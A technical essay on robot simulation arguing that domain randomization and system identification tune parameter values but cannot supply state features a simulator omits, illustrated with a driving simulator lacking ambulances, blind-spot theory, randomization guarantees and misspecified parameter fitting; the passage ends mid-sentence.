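# Why domain randomization and system identification do not repair missing state features

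## Simulators, their parameters and the features they leave out

A robot simulator is a program that predicts how a robot and its surroundings will move and what the robot's sensors will register. Engineers use simulators to train and test control software for robot arms, walking machines, drones and self-driving cars, because simulated crashes do no damage and simulations can run faster than real time. Every simulator differs from the real world. Roboticists call this difference the reality gap, and it is a common reason why software that works in simulation fails on the real machine.

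Two repairs are widely used. Domain randomization trains the software in many versions of the simulator, each with randomly drawn values for quantities such as mass, friction or lighting. System identification sets those values to fit measurements from the real machine. Both change only values that the simulator already contains, so one objection is that neither can add something that matters in the world but has no counterpart in the simulator.

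### What a simulator computes at each step

A simulator's state is a list of values that describes the situation at one moment, including the positions and speeds of the robot's joints and the positions of the objects. At each step, the simulator uses the current state and the robot's action to compute the state a fraction of a second later. In symbols, s′ = f(s, a; ξ), where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and ξ the simulator's parameters. A second function turns the state into sensor readings, such as a camera image. *RoboColiseum* (2026), a paper on simulated robot evaluation, describes its simulator this way, with separate parameters for the robot, the objects, the control settings and the camera.

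Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, a technical report from the University of Sussex, describes a simple simulator of a Khepera, a two-wheeled, disc-shaped robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors that respond to nearby objects. Ten times per simulated second, the program multiplied each motor signal by 0.8 to get a wheel speed in centimetres per second, moved and turned the robot accordingly, and then calculated each sensor's reading between the walls of a corridor. The robot's position and heading are part of the state, while the factor 0.8 and the corridor's width are parameters. The program left out momentum, so the simulated robot stopped as soon as its motors did.

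The software being trained is a policy, a rule that chooses an action from what the robot senses. In reinforcement learning, the usual training method, the simulator returns a numerical reward after each action, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward. A policy with memory also uses past observations and actions. Training rewards whatever works in the simulator, including tricks that no real robot could perform. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, that a policy can score very well by exploiting modelling errors and corner cases in the simulator.

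A simulator parameter is a number in the program that the user can set, such as the mass of an arm segment or the position of a camera. A state feature is a variable or category that separates one situation from another, such as whether the puck is to the left of the gripper, whether the motor is hot, or whether an ambulance is behind the car. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) describes training a robot arm to push a puck across a table. The simulator's state had 52 dimensions, which covered the positions and velocities of the arm's joints, the position of the gripper, and the position, orientation and motion of the puck. Separately, the simulator had 95 parameters that the researchers varied. Changing a parameter changes how one situation leads to the next, but it does not add a variable to the state. All the versions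 of a simulator that a user can reach by changing parameters form a simulator family, and every member of a family describes the world with the same variables and the same kinds of object.

### A driving simulator without ambulances

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving policy trained in a simulator that has roads, turns, traffic and places to stop, but no emergency vehicles. When an ambulance comes up behind the car on a real street, a human driver would pull over. The policy keeps driving, with no sign of uncertainty, because it represents a street with an ambulance and a street without one as the same state. The paper calls a simulated state that hides such an error a blind spot, and argues that no amount of further training in the same simulator would remove it.

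The story is hypothetical, and the paper's experiments used two simple games, but the story isolates the problem well. An engineer could vary the grip of the tyres, the weight of the car and the colour of every other vehicle, or fit each of them to measurements from a real street, and the simulated streets would still have no ambulance on them. The car's sensors need not be at fault. A real camera would record the ambulance clearly, but training never gave the car a reason to pull over when it saw one.

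### Domain randomization

The idea of training on deliberately randomized simulations predates the term "domain randomization". It took shape in the 1990s in evolutionary robotics, where researchers evolved neural-network controllers by scoring many candidates at a task, then keeping and varying the best. This took days on physical robots, so they wanted simulators. In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey's *Noise and The Reality Gap* described a simulator of the Khepera robot that used parameters measured on the robot itself. When the simulation had more noise than the real robot, controllers evolved that used the noise, and these failed badly on the real robot.

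*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997), the journal version of the Sussex report, turned that lesson into a procedure. The designer decides which interactions between robot and environment are sufficient for the desired behaviour, and models those. Everything else in the simulator varies at random from one trial to the next, so widely that no controller can benefit from relying on it. The modelled interactions also vary, but only a little, so that controllers learn to tolerate errors in the model. The variation between trials is essential because controllers can exploit noise that is present in the same way in every trial, as the 1995 runs had shown.

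Jakobi tested a robot in a T-shaped maze. A light shone from one side of the first corridor, and the robot had to remember which side and turn that way at the junction. The simulator modelled two straight corridors and left out the junction. At the end of the first corridor, it turned the robot ninety degrees and placed it in the second. The simulated second corridor had a wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening, so Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall unreliable by setting them high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. He also chose a random corridor width between 13 and 23 cm for each trial. Controllers that did well in this simulator also worked in the real maze.

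The abstract of the article claims that for simulators built in this way "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete they are". *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021), a review of the later literature, quotes the sentence without the condition attached to it. The argument depends on that condition. Jakobi required the simulator to include whatever the behaviour depends on, and warned that a designer too keen on saving computation may leave out so much that what remains cannot support the behaviour. For the unmodelled parts, his random variation served only to make the controller ignore them. That works for a wall the robot does not need to sense, but a driver must respond to an ambulance, so by Jakobi's rule the simulator should model it.

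Twenty years later, two groups, both with members from OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, brought the approach to deep learning. According to Muratore and colleagues, the main difference from the early work is that recent methods change the simulator's parameters directly. But Jakobi had already come close to that by randomizing corridor widths.

1. Choose the parameters to vary and a range for each. Peng and colleagues let the mass of each arm segment range from a quarter of its default to four times the default, and the puck's mass from 0.1 to 0.4 kg; the real puck weighed about 0.2 kg.
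2. At the start of each practice episode, draw a value for every parameter and normally keep it until the episode ends. An episode in the puck task lasted about four seconds. Redrawing everything at each step would make learning much harder and can produce nonsense: Muratore and colleagues point out that a stack of cubes whose sizes change at every instant falls apart or merges.
3. Train a single policy on all the draws, so as to maximize its average reward over the whole range. The policy does not receive the drawn values. If it has memory, it can infer something about them from how the arm and the puck have responded so far.

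On the real arm, the policy with memory succeeded in 89 per cent of 28 trials, while a policy without memory, trained in a single fixed simulator, failed in all 10 of its trials. These two policies differed in both memory and randomization. A policy trained with randomization but without memory succeeded in 67 per cent of 12 trials, so most of the gain seems to come from randomization and a smaller part from memory, though the samples are small. Peng and colleagues also left single parameters out of the randomization. Success fell to 29 per cent when they held the delay between actions fixed in training, but only to 64 per cent when they fixed the masses of the arm segments. The delay mattered a great deal, and they could vary it because they had included it as a parameter in their simulator.

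Randomization, then, spares engineers much of the work of measuring dynamics, and it also spares them the need for realistic graphics. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate simple geometric objects on a table from a single camera image. In simulation, they gave the objects, table, floor and robot random colours, gradients and checker patterns, changed the number and position of the lights, moved the camera within a small box and added up to ten irrelevant objects to the table. The network had seen no photographs of the scene, yet on 480 of them, covering eight shapes, it located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. The height of the table stayed fixed throughout, much as Jakobi would have advised, because the network needed a constant height to work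 out a position from one uncalibrated camera's image.

Learning fails altogether if the randomization ranges are too wide, as both Jakobi and the 2021 review report. Researchers also have to choose the ranges, so many measure the robot first.

### System identification

System identification looks for the parameter values with which the simulator best reproduces real data. In robotics it goes back at least to the 1980s, when researchers noticed that the equations for rigid bodies are linear in certain combinations of masses, lengths and moments of inertia, and fitted those combinations by ordinary linear regression. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, ETH Zurich, 2025) presents a recent procedure for walking robots.

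They fix the robot's body in place so that its legs swing freely in the air, and send all the joints a wave-like command that sweeps from slow to fast for 20 to 60 seconds, recording every joint position. Then they replay exactly the same commands in 4,096 simulated copies of the robot, each with different parameter values. For every joint there are four unknowns: inertia, damping, friction and a constant offset in the measured angle. One delay applies to the whole machine. A four-legged robot with twelve joints therefore has 49 values to fit. The program scores each copy by the average squared distance between simulated and real joint positions:

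error(ξ) = (1/k) Σ ‖q_real − q_sim(ξ)‖²

Here q is the joint positions, the sum runs over the k recorded moments, and ξ is the parameters. An evolutionary search tries new parameter values close to those that scored well, repeating the replay until the match stops improving, which takes 10 to 24 hours.

Adding parameters does not always improve the fit. Multiplying a joint's inertia, its damping and the two settings of its controller by the same factor leaves the motion exactly the same, so these values cannot all be recovered from recordings of it. Bjelonic and colleagues therefore treat the controller settings as known and caution against adding parameters freely. After fitting the rest, they trained walking policies without randomizing the robot's dynamics, though they still varied pushes, terrain and ground friction, and deployed the method on more than ten robots. One of them, ANYmal,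 used 32 per cent less energy to walk than with the previous best method. This was partly due to a reward built around energy losses, but a policy trained for one well-measured robot can also exploit that robot's dynamics in a way that a policy trained to work on many different robots cannot.

Two other recent papers report similar results. For an industrial arm with heavy joint friction, *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a typical joint error of about 7 degrees with friction, rotor inertia and motor delay left at zero, and under 2 degrees after fitting them. In *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025), fitting the motors' friction, damping and inertia cut the average drift between simulated and real position from 1.13 m to 0.16 m. The second paper also reports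 how the policy performed on the real robot, which matters more than the fit. The average unwanted rotation fell from 109 to 27 degrees.

For appearance, the nearest equivalent is camera calibration, in which engineers estimate where the camera is and how its lens maps the scene onto the image. Newer methods reconstruct a whole scene from photographs. *RoboColiseum* keeps such calibration separate from the fitting of dynamics, since an image does not measure the full physical state. Engineers often use fitting and randomization in sequence. For a robot hand and arm, *AdaDexTrack* (2026) first fits the stiffness and damping of each joint to recorded motion. It then randomizes masses, friction and damping around their nominal values, using a wider range for the objects in the hand because they vary more than the robot does.

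### Four ways a simulator can be wrong

To understand domain randomization and system identification, we need some idea of what they are meant to correct. There are four errors to distinguish, and the 2026 survey divides the causes of the reality gap in a partly similar way.

A wrong value is a simulator parameter that differs from its value in the real world. For example, the industrial arm's simulator had a parameter for joint friction, but it was set to zero while the real joints had friction. Domain randomization and system identification are both meant for this kind of error, and the results above show that they work.

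A missing mechanism is a physical effect that the simulator leaves out even though it represents the variables involved. For example, a simulator may track a drone's velocity but omit air drag, a force that grows with speed. No parameter setting reproduces drag exactly. But because the state includes velocity, a policy can in principle learn to act differently at high and low speeds, and randomizing other forces may prepare it well enough for drag.

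Some quantities are missing from the simulator's state, and if one of them matters in the real world, the simulator lacks a hidden variable. Battery charge is often one of these quantities. As Aljalbout and colleagues explain, the torque a motor can deliver depends on the battery's voltage, which sags under load and changes with the temperature and age of the cells, and simulators rarely model any of this. A user can weaken the motors for a whole episode by changing a parameter, but this does not represent a robot that grows weaker because of how hard it has worked during the past ten minutes. Motor temperature raises a similar difficulty, and the procedure from Zurich relies on temperature having only a mild influence while the robot records its data.

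The ambulance is an example of a missing kind of object or situation. The simulator lacks the whole category, including how ambulances look, how they behave and the rules that other drivers follow around them.

An omission can fit more than one category. Tobin and colleagues list gear backlash, the small play between the teeth of two gears, among the physical effects that simulators of the time did not capture. Backlash can be described as a missing mechanism, but leaving it out also omits a hidden variable, because what a gear does next depends on which side of the gap its teeth are resting on, and a simulator with perfectly tight gears has no variable for that.

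The claim that changing parameters cannot repair a simulator applies strictly to missing hidden variables and missing kinds of object or situation, which are both missing features. It applies partly to missing mechanisms, because parameters can closely imitate some of them over the range of motion that a robot uses. It does not cover wrong values. The survey's recipe for moving policies from simulation to reality follows the same priorities. Its first step, before any fitting or randomizing, is to design a simulation that represents every variable relevant to the task.

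## Why changing parameter values cannot add a distinction

A simulator that leaves out a relevant variable represents different real situations with the same state. Changing parameter values cannot make up for this. The argument has four steps and depends on what a policy can do with the states it receives.

### Many real states, one simulator state

Let S_real be the set of real situations and S_sim the set of states that the simulator can represent. Let φ: S_real → S_sim map each real situation to its simulator state. Because the simulator leaves things out, φ maps many real situations to the same state. For example, suppose the simulator has no ambulances. If r₁ is a street with an ambulance behind the car and r₂ is the same street without it, then φ(r₁) = φ(r₂) = s.

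1. Every member of the simulator family has the same set of states S_sim, whatever the values of the parameters ξ.
2. Training, whether in one member of the family or across many, produces a policy π that assigns an action to each state in S_sim.
3. In a real situation r, the policy takes the action π(φ(r)). Since r₁ and r₂ share the state s, it takes the same action π(s) in both.
4. If no action is acceptable in both r₁ and r₂, then π(s) is wrong in at least one of them.

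The parameters play no part after the first step. A wider randomization range or a better-fitted value can lead training to a different policy, but every possible policy maps states in S_sim to actions, and no such mapping separates r₁ from r₂. A policy that chooses actions at random does not help either, since it would pull over with the same probability in both situations.

The argument matters only where the merged situations need different actions. Every simulator merges a huge number of situations, such as streets that differ only in their houses' curtains, and nearly all of these mergers are harmless. Anyone who blames a failure on a missing feature therefore has to name two merged situations and show that they need different actions.

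Ramakrishnan and colleagues build their definition of a blind spot on this mapping. They assume a function A(r, a) that equals 1 if action a is unacceptable in the real situation r, and 0 if it is acceptable. In their experiments, an action counted as acceptable if its long-run value came within a set margin of the best action's. A simulator state s is a blind spot of the policy π if

there is a real situation r with φ(r) = s and A(r, π(s)) = 1.

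A state is a blind spot if the policy's action is unacceptable in even one of the real situations behind it. The definition therefore depends on the policy as well as the simulator. If π pulled over in s, and pulling over on an ordinary street were acceptable, s would not be a blind spot. The definition also covers more cases than the four-step argument, because a state counts as a blind spot even when some other action would have been acceptable in every real situation behind it. Better training could remove that kind of blind spot. But if no single action is acceptable in all the situations behind s, then s is a blind spot for every policy, and only a finer set of states can remove it.

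*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) represents the true state as a list of features and a blind spot as a list of zeros and ones, where a 1 hides the corresponding feature. In one test, an agent on a ten-by-ten grid had to collect green objects and avoid red ones. The full state consisted of an object's horizontal distance, vertical distance and colour, but the agent could not observe the colour. Red and green objects at the same distances therefore gave the agent identical states, and it treated both as green. More practice could shorten its route to an object but could not teach it to avoid the red ones. The paper concludes that errors of this kind call for added perception, while better training can reduce other errors.

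### The ambulance in numbers

Suppose an ambulance is behind the car at 2 per cent of the moments when the policy must choose between driving on and pulling over. The reward for driving on is 1 if there is no ambulance and −100 if there is one. The reward for pulling over is −1 if there is no ambulance, because of the lost time, and 0 if there is one. These invented figures illustrate how much reward the policy loses when it can't tell whether an ambulance is there.

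| Policy | No ambulance (98%) | Ambulance (2%) | Real average | Simulator average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive on | 1 | −100 | −1.02 | 1 |
| Always pull over | −1 | 0 | −0.98 | −1 |
| Pull over only for an ambulance | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | not available |

The first average is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−100) = −1.02, and the others are calculated the same way. The simulator has no entry for the last policy because its states lack the information that this policy requires.

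In the simulator, the reward is 1 for driving on and −1 for pulling over. Driving on is better at every value of tyre friction, because changing the friction never adds an ambulance to the street. It is therefore also better on average over any distribution of friction values, and at any single value fitted to real braking data. The resulting policy receives a reward of 1 per decision in every simulated test and −1.02 on the real street.

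Always pulling over would do slightly better on the street, because ambulances appear there 2 per cent of the time, just above the break-even frequency of 2/102, or about 1.96 per cent. If they appeared only 1 per cent of the time, always driving on would do much better, at −0.01 against −0.99 for pulling over. So even the choice between two policies that ignore ambulances depends on how common ambulances are, which cannot be learned from the simulator.

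Practice on real streets would not solve the problem by itself. If the policy still received the same states, it could learn from real rewards to pull over every time, but this would only raise its average reward from −1.02 to −0.98, still far below 0.98. For this reason, Ramakrishnan and colleagues advise against simply updating the policy. They use feedback from a human or another expert to predict where the blind spots are, so the car can ask for help there. In the example, asking before every decision would be worthwhile if each question reduced the reward by less than 1.96.

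A single action marked unacceptable proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of acceptable actions can rule one out, because the same state may also represent a real situation that the observer has not yet seen. If ambulances appear independently in 2 per cent of decisions, an observer who watches 50 decisions has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none. The observer would need to watch about 150 decisions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

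### A guarantee for domain randomization

Domain randomization often works, and *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) analyzes mathematically when it should. The paper treats each version of the simulator as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the next state. The versions differ only in those probabilities. Each training episode lasts H steps and uses one version, drawn at random. The paper assumes that training finds, among policies with memory, the one with the highest average reward over all the versions.

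They then measure how much this policy loses in the real world:

Gap(π) = V*_real − V^π_real

Here V*_real is the total reward that the best possible policy for the real world would collect in H steps, and V^π_real is the total that π collects there. The reward per step is at most 1, so the gap between them cannot exceed H. The average loss per step stays constant if the gap grows in proportion to H, and shrinks towards zero if the gap grows more slowly.

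The bound on the gap depends on how easily the policy can tell the versions apart. If there are finitely many versions, and any two have clearly different next-state probabilities for at least one state and action, the gap grows no faster than log³H. If some versions are nearly alike, the gap grows no faster than about √H. Leaving constants aside, the loss per step would then be about a hundredth over 10,000 steps and about a thousandth over a million. Chen and colleagues also prove that for every policy there is some family of simulators on which the gap reaches the order of √H, so no training method could improve on that rate in general.

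The proof compares the trained policy with a simpler one that a designer could write by hand. When the versions differ clearly, the hand-written policy visits the states where they differ, tries the actions that separate them, rules out the versions that do not match the results, and then acts optimally for the one that remains. If this policy loses at most C in each of M versions, the trained policy's losses across all M versions add up to at most M × C, because it has the best average over them. None of these losses can be negative, so the trained policy's loss in any single version, including the real world, is also at most M × C.

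That last step requires the real world to be a member of the family, which Chen and colleagues state as an assumption. They also assume that all the versions share one set of states. Ruling out versions is a good strategy if the real world is among them, but otherwise the policy may discard versions until one remains and then act perfectly for that wrong version.

The ambulance example violates both assumptions. The policy that always drives on earns 0.98 − (−1.02) = 2 less per decision than a policy that pulls over only for ambulances, so it loses 2H over H decisions. Rescaling the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, as in the theorem, would change the slope, but the loss would still grow in proportion to H. Memory would not slow this growth, because a record of ten thousand streets that looked like simulated ones contains no information about whether there is an ambulance on the next street.

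The theorem has further conditions that matter even when the family is complete. When a parameter such as friction can take any value in a range, the family is infinite, and the chance of drawing exactly the real value is zero. For such families, Chen and colleagues require a positive chance of drawing a version close to the real one and a policy reward that changes smoothly between neighbouring versions. They give an example of a large family without this smoothness in which the gap is of order H.

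They also require that some policy can get from any state to any other within a limited number of steps on average. A robot arm usually meets this condition because it can swing back, but a crashed car cannot return to the moment before the crash. Without the condition, the gap can again be of order H, so the guarantee is of little use for mistakes that cannot be undone.

### What later theory assumes

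Later work has improved these rates and extended the analysis to other kinds of system. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) tightened the bound for clearly different versions from log³H to log H. Ignoring constants, log H is smaller than √H from the start, whereas log³H does not fall below √H until H reaches about 24 million steps.

Fickinger and colleagues mainly study a method that combines fitting with randomization. The method takes a fixed record of real transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and finds the distribution over simulator parameters that makes this record most probable. Training then draws parameters from that distribution instead of from a wide range chosen by hand. They prove that the distribution converges to the true parameter values as the record grows. They assume that such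 values exist, meaning that the simulator matches the real world at some parameter setting, and that the policy observes the full state. They also assume that the simulator gives every recorded transition at least some minimum probability, which excludes records of events the simulator cannot produce.

The record must also be informative. If two parameter settings predict the same outcomes for every state and action in the record, more data of the same kind will not separate them. Fickinger and colleagues write, "No method can distinguish parameters that are observationally identical." The four-step argument applies the same reasoning to situations instead of parameter settings.

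An appendix to the paper drops the assumption that the real world belongs to the family. The fit then goes to whichever distribution in the family explains the record best, and the policy's gap in the real world is at most

its gap in the fitted simulator + 4H²Δ

where Δ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the real and the fitted probabilities of the next state, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the gap can never exceed H, this limit is informative only if Δ is below 1/(4H). For a task of 100 steps, the fitted simulator would have to be accurate to within a quarter of one per cent in every state.

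Even here, the real world and the simulator share the same states, actions and rewards, which leaves the ambulance out. The car may move the same way whether or not an ambulance is behind it, so a simulator could predict every recorded movement perfectly, with Δ = 0, and still omit the reward of −100. Because the record contains no rewards, this omission would not worsen the fit.

In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) study linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control signal, plus random noise. The weights are the unknown parameters, and the aim is to keep a quadratic cost low. They estimate the weights from N experiments and randomize over the region that probably contains the true ones. They prove that the extra cost, compared with the best controller, then falls in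 proportion to 1/N, the fastest rate any method can achieve. In their numerical tests on a system with three state variables, randomization also stabilized the system after fewer experiments than simply treating the estimate as exact, though they could not prove this advantage.

The randomized region is constructed to contain the true weights with high probability, so the real system again belongs to the family, as Fujinami and colleagues point out. They add that a main explanation for the success of domain randomization in robotics is its robustness to models of the wrong form, but they leave the theory of this robustness to future work. The existing guarantees therefore do not cover the property that practitioners may value most, though the lack of a theorem does not show that randomization fails outside the family.

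Two papers study how to compute such controllers. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) presents an algorithm that lowers the controller's average cost over a sample of systems at every step while keeping all of them stable. It looks for a single controller that acts on the current state, so every system in the sample must have the same state variables. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, let the controller use past states too. They keep one fully observed set of state variables and vary only the weights. Their guarantee requires the weights to differ between systems by no more than a set amount.

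*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) addresses what its title calls "arbitrary dynamics shift". The next-state probabilities in the training environment and the new one may differ without limit, but the states, actions and costs must be the same. The paper considers a policy that imitates an expert and may stop whenever its training no longer determines its action. The learner receives the expert's states and actions from the training environment, but only the expert's states from the new one. The algorithm keeps a small set of policies that all agree with the training record, follows one of them, and stops as soon as another would act differently.

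Stopping makes sense in a state that never came up in training, such as a snow-covered road that the policy can recognize as new. But if the state has no feature for ambulances, the policy cannot distinguish a street with an ambulance from an ordinary one. Policies that agree on ordinary streets will agree here too, and the car will drive on. The guarantee also covers only what happens before the policy stops, so it leaves out the danger of stopping in traffic.

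### Memory and variables that leave a trace

The four-step argument applies to a policy that reads only the present state. Two situations that look the same now may have different histories, so a policy with memory may be able to infer a variable that the simulator never represented.

The 2026 paper by Fujinami and colleagues gives a small example of what memory can do. A system has a single state variable x, and its next value is ax + u, where u is the control signal and a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without control, the magnitude of x grows without limit in both cases. A controller without memory sets u = kx, so the next value is (a + k)x. The magnitude of x shrinks only if a + k is between −1 and 1. This requires k to be below −0.1 when a = 1.1 and above 0.1 when a = −1.1, so no value of k works for both.

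A controller that remembers one step can stabilize both systems by setting u to −0.21 times the previous value of x. The previous value helps because it carries information about a. Successive values tend to have the same sign if a is positive and to alternate in sign if a is negative. Subtracting a small fraction of the previous value therefore counteracts the growth in either case, without an explicit estimate of a.

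Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their more general model. Without memory, the policy cannot work out which version of the simulator it is in, and in the worst case its loss grows in proportion to H. Both results concern parameters that the simulator has, and they extend to hidden variables only if those variables have effects similar to the effects of simulated parameters. For example, a real robot with a low battery moves its joints a little more slowly than commanded, and so does a simulated robot with weak motors. If training included weak motors, the policy has learned to push harder when the joints lag, which will probably also work when the battery is low. Experiments on real robots using policies with memory give this reply some support.

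The reply works only if the hidden variable affects what the policy observes, and some version of the simulator produced a similar effect and rewarded a suitable response. The battery may meet both conditions. The ambulance might meet the first, because other drivers pull over as it approaches and a policy could observe their positions. It would not meet the second if no simulated driver ever pulled over for an ambulance, because training would never have connected such movements with a reward for pulling over.

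A gradual change is harder to handle than a constant difference. Randomized parameters normally stay fixed during an episode, so training gives a policy no reason to estimate the motor strength again once it has identified it in the first few seconds. The hand-written policy in the proof by Chen and colleagues likewise follows one fixed plan once it has identified its world. None of these randomized simulators matches a robot whose battery runs down as it works, and modelling that would require adding battery charge to the simulator as a new state variable.

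The four steps still hold if histories replace states. Two real situations still receive the same action if everything the policy has observed up to that point is the same in both. Memory makes such coincidences rarer, often much rarer. How much it helps with a hidden variable depends in practice on how soon that variable affects the observations. A worn gearbox may affect them in the first second of movement, while a patch of oil on a factory floor has no effect until the robot steps on it.

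### What the camera records

Modern policies often receive camera images instead of a list of variables. An image with an ambulance differs from one without, so the policy can, in principle, act differently in the two cases. Whether two real situations produce the same input depends on the sensor. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that lidar, which measures distances with laser light, records shape but not colour. A car with only lidar could not tell a red traffic light from a green one, however well it was trained.

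With a camera, the argument is weaker but still applies. Training did not shape the network's response to an ambulance, so the network might brake for the unfamiliar vehicle or treat it as a van. A correct response would be luck or would come from some other source of data. For example, a network first trained on ordinary photographs may have learned from them to distinguish ambulances from vans, but the driving policy still has to learn what to do with that distinction.

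Randomizing appearance can make matters worse by teaching the policy to ignore a distinction that the camera records. If the simulator paints every vehicle in random colours and patterns so that the policy will cope with any real car, some simulated vans will be white with red stripes. A policy that pulled over for them would earn −1 instead of 1 each time, and training would remove the habit. The method is meant to make a network ignore appearance, and it worked when Tobin and colleagues wanted a network to find objects whatever their colour. Applied to vehicles, it rewards the policy for ignoring some of the marks by which a real driver recognizes an ambulance. Experiments are needed to show how far this goes in a particular network, since the policy might still respond to flashing lights or a siren if nothing in the randomization resembled them.

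Rich observations can also help. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that blind spots occur systematically and correlate with features that the policy does receive. An ambulance, for example, tends to be larger than a car and to have certain colours, which the policy can observe even if it has no category for ambulances. Their method learns to predict from such features where the policy is likely to be wrong. But someone must mark the policy's real-world errors, because the simulator contains no errors of this kind. The stopping rule of Goel and colleagues could help for a similar reason. If the states are images, an ambulance produces an image that never occurred in training, and policies that agreed on every training image may disagree about it.

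### A parameter fixed at zero

A more formal objection is that parameters and features differ only in how they are described. A simulator without ambulances is the same as one in which ambulances appear with probability p, where p is zero. On this view, the engineer set a parameter to the wrong value, and domain randomization would add the missing distinction by varying p between 0 and 5 per cent.

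This is mathematically correct. For any missing feature, one can write a larger simulator that includes it and recover the original by setting a parameter to zero. But the larger simulator belongs to a larger family with more states, and Step 1 of the argument holds only for a given family. Whether parameters can capture a feature therefore depends on the family.

The practical claim still holds, because someone must first think to add the parameter. Domain randomization and system identification both start from a given list of parameters and do not extend it. An engineer who has never thought of ambulances cannot randomize the ambulance parameter p. A fitting program cannot estimate p from recorded driving if neither the record nor the simulator has a variable for ambulances. It will adjust the parameters it has, and may distort them. One can imagine endless parameters of this sort, for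 fallen trees, marching bands, loose dogs and so on, all set to zero in the existing simulator, and the objection does not help an engineer choose which to raise.

Setting p is also the smallest part of adding ambulances. The parameter has no effect until someone models how an ambulance looks and moves, makes the other drivers respond to it, and rewards the policy for getting out of its way. The objection fits air drag much better, because adding drag takes only one extra term in an equation, with a coefficient that was previously zero, and leaves the state the same. Treating an omission as a parameter set to zero is therefore fairly natural for a missing mechanism but rather strained for a missing kind of object.

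Once the feature is in the simulator, domain randomization and system identification can both help with it. An engineer can randomize the size, speed and markings of the simulated ambulances, or fit their speed to recordings. The best action also no longer depends on how often ambulances appear. In the numerical example, a policy that could not detect ambulances had to switch from driving on to pulling over when their frequency passed 1.96 per cent. A policy that can detect them should pull over when there is one and drive on otherwise. Raising the share of training cases with ambulances from 2 to 30 per cent would therefore give the policy more practice without changing what it should do.

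## What fitting does when the simulator lacks something

A fitting program returns parameter values even when no setting of the parameters can reproduce the real machine. Those values depend on where the engineers took their measurements, and collecting more data narrows the error bars without making the values more correct.

### Fitting a straight line to a curved machine

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, demonstrate this with a "simple machine" that turns effort x into work y. Their simulator computes y = θx, where θ is the rate at which the machine would convert effort into work if it lost nothing. The real machine loses some work to friction, and the loss grows with effort:

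y = 0.65x / (1 + x/20)

At very low effort the loss is negligible and the output rises at a rate of 0.65, so 0.65 is the physically correct value of θ. At x = 4 the real output is 2.17, while the simulator with the correct θ computes 2.60.

Suppose that engineers measure the machine at efforts spread evenly over some range and fit θ by least squares. With unlimited data, the estimate is

θ* = ∫ x·y dx / ∫ x² dx

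where both integrals run over the measured range. For efforts from 0 to 4 this gives 0.566, and for efforts from 0 to 2 it gives 0.605. Both estimates are too low, and they differ although the machine is the same, because a straight line has to be flatter to follow the part of the curve where friction matters more.

O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, a set of lecture slides, gives estimates from simulated noisy measurements, with their standard deviations in brackets:

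| Number of measurements | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the true value of 0.65 is about three standard deviations above the estimate from 11 measurements and more than six above the estimate from 91. The only estimate close to the true value, 0.656, is close because of chance noise, since adding measurements over the same range moves the estimate towards 0.605.

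The fitted value of θ is wrong, but it can still improve predictions. At x = 6 the real machine produces 3.0. The simulator predicts 3.4 with θ = 0.566, the value fitted on the range from 0 to 4, and 3.9 with the physically correct value, 0.65. Lowering θ partly makes up for the missing friction, so the fitted value is the better choice for an engineer who only wants good predictions. It becomes a problem if someone takes it for the machine's true efficiency, or uses the simulator at efforts far from the measured ones.

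With two parameters, the errors are harder to foresee. O'Hagan's other example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator has one parameter for the initial heating rate, whose true value is 10, and one for the cooling, whose true value is 0.413. It assumes exponential cooling, which is slightly wrong. With 91 measurements from the first unit of time, the fit gives 10.57 and 0.159, and the simulator predicts a peak temperature of 19.4 at time 5.0. The real peak is 12.2 at time 2.2. With measurements over the first four units of time, the cooling estimate is almost correct, at 0.401, and the predicted peak improves to 11.9, but the estimated heating rate moves further from its true value, to 12.77. A better match to the data therefore doesn't mean that every parameter is closer to its true value.

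Statisticians have proved a general version of this result. Bayesian fitting starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible parameter value, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, study what happens when the real world is not in the family. They prove that, for independent measurements and under some technical conditions, the posterior concentrates around the member of the family closest to the truth. "Closest" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average over real data of

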